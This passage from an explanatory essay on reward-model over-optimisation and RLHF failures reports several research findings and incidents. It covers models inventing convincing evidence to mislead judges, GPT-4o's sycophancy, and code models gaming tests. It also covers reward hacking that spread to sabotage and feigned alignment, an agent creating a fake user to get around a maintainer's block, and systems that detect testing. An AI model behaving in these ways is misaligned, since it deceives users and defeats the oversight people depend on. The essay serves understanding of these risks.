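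The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation. The researchers measured how far the language model had moved from its starting policy by its KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over its own answers. If d is the square root of that number, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

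R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Larger reward models had a smaller β. If α is 1 and β is 0.3, for example, the gold score is 2.6 at a distance of 5, 3.1 at 10 and 2.0 at 20, and it returns to its starting value at 28. The gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, whatever the values of α and β.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra words have stopped helping. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. If its score were the true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, half of every gain in the score would be real, and quality would keep rising.

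DeepSeek ran into over-optimisation while developing R1. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* shows that the reward for helpfulness rose during training while the model's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse. DeepSeek attributes this to biases in the reward model. That is plausible, but part of the decline may have been a real trade-off between helpfulness and skill at contest programming.

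*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which training raised a model's proxy reward while its accuracy on 320 held-out legal questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

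Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits them too. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Not every faulty reward model produces a peak and a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so choosing the one it scores highest does no harm. Errors matter when they favour particular behaviour that training can then increase.

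### How far to train

The obvious remedy is to stop before the peak, but designers who have no gold score can't see where it is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far it is worth going with a given amount of feedback. They prove that the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence the designers allow, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the guarantee stops rising, and further training risks exploiting the reward model's errors. They therefore recommend that K grow only with the logarithm of M.

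Feedback has steeply diminishing returns under this formula. Even if p is 1, the most favourable value, increasing the comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from 4.2σ to 5.2σ. The proof assumes that judging one answer reveals nothing about the quality of any other, which is too pessimistic for real reward models. But when the three researchers tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, it fitted the results very well.

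The usual way to limit K is to penalize moving away from the starting policy. In the OpenAI experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any distance, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the settings. A small distance isn't always safe. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the approximate KL divergence was still below 0.01.

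Fresh feedback addresses the cause more directly, because people can judge the odd answers that training has begun to produce. With the illustrative values above, one run to a distance of 20 ends with a gold score of 2.0, while four runs to a distance of 5, each with a new reward model, would end with 4 × 2.6, or about 10. This calculation optimistically assumes that each new reward model is as useful as the first. Wolf and colleagues found that most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also describes gains that shrink with each round.

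### Judges who miss the error

Better reward models don't help if the people giving feedback are wrong. In an early OpenAI demonstration, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned only to look as if it was doing so, and the people judging it approved.

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with language models under ordinary training. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. The researchers knew which outputs were correct. They recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

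The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from the public's preferences between chatbots, and the other from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward stood in for human judgement, since the students had mostly relied on a couple of simple tests of their own. It agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with one another.

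| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

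After training, the outputs were hardly more often correct, but people approved of them more. With one of the reward models, the people judging answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't trying less hard.

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and was less likely to contradict itself. The programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests a judge typically tried. In one case, its program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%. But the original model's program failed the judge's first test.

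The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on testing. Readability was a neutral sub-goal because the reward for programs did not depend on it, and losing it made the remaining errors harder for people to find.

Both models had only 7 billion parameters, and judges with more time would presumably catch more errors. Still, the faulty reward is the most likely cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Rewarding true correctness is possible only where somebody knows the right answer.

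The researchers tried to detect misleading answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing on the programs here. A probe of this kind had been almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

Other models can help the judges by criticising an answer, arguing against it or writing extra tests. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such help hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. In one encouraging study, Kirchner and colleagues trained a language model to convince a smaller verifier, and its honest solutions also became easier for people to judge.

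### Answers that please

Judges can also misrate an answer because they like what it says. An answer that agrees with the user or praises their plan may get a better rating than one that points out a mistake, and the user is often the one giving the rating. An agent that learns to say what its judges want to hear is called sycophantic.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

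A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer loses 0.3 on the main reward and gains 0.2 from users' ratings. With both weights at 1, flattery lowers the total reward. If the weight of the main reward drops to 0.6, the loss shrinks to 0.18, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested alone.

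Like the reward, the tests before the release relied too much on users' immediate reactions, which come before users can know whether an answer was good advice. OpenAI offered the new model to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but the company released it because of the users' reactions. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

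OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to holding back a model that behaves badly even when users rate it well. Both are sensible responses to this failure, but the company gave no measurements of how well they work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treats sycophancy as one of several strategies that work together, including padding and invented reasoning, so penalising flattery alone may leave the others in place.

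### Behaviour nobody compared

So far the judges have looked at the relevant behaviour and misjudged it. They may also never consider it. Suppose residents care about noise as well as doors, and the reward model scores each delivery as

R = u × (door closed) + v × (quiet)

Training depends only on the difference in R between the two clips in each pair. If both clips are always equally quiet, v cancels out, so it could be zero or even negative without changing any prediction. If some clips are noisier but the video has no sound, the judges' choices won't depend on noise, and training will push v towards zero. Either way, the robot gets no reliable incentive to be quiet, however many comparisons the residents make.

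Feedback can also leave gaps when it covers only some situations. Judges who see only weekday morning deliveries can't teach the robot how to behave at night. Most of the examples DeepSeek used for R1's imitation training consisted of a single question and answer. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this may limit the model in longer conversations. Feedback collected mainly on single answers would leave the same gap.

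Written criteria help only if somebody measures whether the agent meets them. OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave explicitly discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release tracked it. An agent can also meet the wording of a criterion without its substance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a system in which an automatically rewritten prompt raised the measured quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had begun to imitate the expected vocabulary but was no better at identifying defects.

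### When cheating spreads

A gap in one reward can affect behaviour unrelated to that reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in documents or in its prompt. They then trained it on such tasks, taken from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its trainers' aims and attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding agent, although it had not been rewarded for any of this.

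Ordinary feedback then fixed only part of the problem. After RLHF on prompts that resembled chats, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

Three measures worked. One was to prevent the model from cheating, and another was to use more varied situations in the safety training. The third, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated on its tasks, but the bad behaviour no longer spread. A plausible explanation is that a model practises disobedience only when it cheats against instructions.

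Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the study doesn't show how often such spreading happens by accident. Other experiments support parts of its findings. Højmark and colleagues measured how much two models changed their behaviour to suit what they believed a grader preferred, before and after training that encouraged reward hacking. When the grader's wishes conflicted with the user's, this change grew from 29 to 83 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 0 to 7 for Kimi K2.5. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat on a simple task also cheated on two standard sets of programming problems, though less on the harder set, probably because cheating was more difficult there.

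### Rewards that a program can check

Designers could rely less on fallible judges and more on results that a program can verify. DeepSeek did this for R1 by rewarding correct answers throughout training and adding preference rewards only near the end. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem then gets no reward for its pleasant tone, and the agent has less to gain from exploiting the judges.

Programs that give feedback can leave gaps too. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast code for graphics chips. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the slow reference code it was supposed to replace, or wrapped it so that the test would pass. When a model can't solve a problem honestly, its cheating attempts may be the only ones that earn reward. GRPO then reinforces them especially strongly, because it compares each attempt with others at the same problem.

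The researchers switched to a more capable model, which could earn reward without cheating, but it still cheated in subtler ways. When asked to combine several operations into one efficient step, it combined the trivial ones and left the computationally demanding one unchanged. The researchers then stopped rewarding any answer that called the existing library's operations. Each fix closed a gap that somebody had found by reading the model's code, so even a verifiable reward depended on people noticing what the checking program missed.

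Mixing the two kinds of reward is still better than using either alone if their faults differ. An answer that fools the judges may fail the tests, and code written only to pass the tests may look wrong to a reader. Mixing them does not help with behaviour that neither reward measures.

### Is better grading enough?

Paul Christiano, who led the work that introduced modern RLHF, lectured in Toronto in November 2026. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he opened his first lecture by saying that he saw a high risk of AI systems taking over from people within three years. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, summarises part of his argument as the claim that AI systems are learning to game the process that grades them. Training rewards them for scoring well, which is not the same as wanting to help.

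His main example came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public software site to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent created a fake user to vouch for the code. The episode fits the account of agents that pursue success at the expense of everything else, but a single case can't show which part of training produced the behaviour. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports another lecture, in which Christiano said that systems can detect when they are being tested and adjust to what they infer the evaluator wants. If so, people may be giving feedback on behaviour that appears only when they are watching.

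According to the introduction to Patel's (2026) interview, *Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Recent models have made others more hopeful. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their written specifications. But it also says the improvement isn't keeping up with the higher stakes. Jan Leike, who worked with Christiano on the 2017 experiments, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that he has never been more optimistic about alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme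 director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, though the article argues that the biggest problems remain.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because the hopeful evidence comes mostly from systems that people can still judge. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about later ones. A person can read a record of what a current model did and decide whether it was acceptable. When a system understands the work better than its judges do, they may have no reliable way to reach the right verdict, which they need both to train the reward model and to find its errors.
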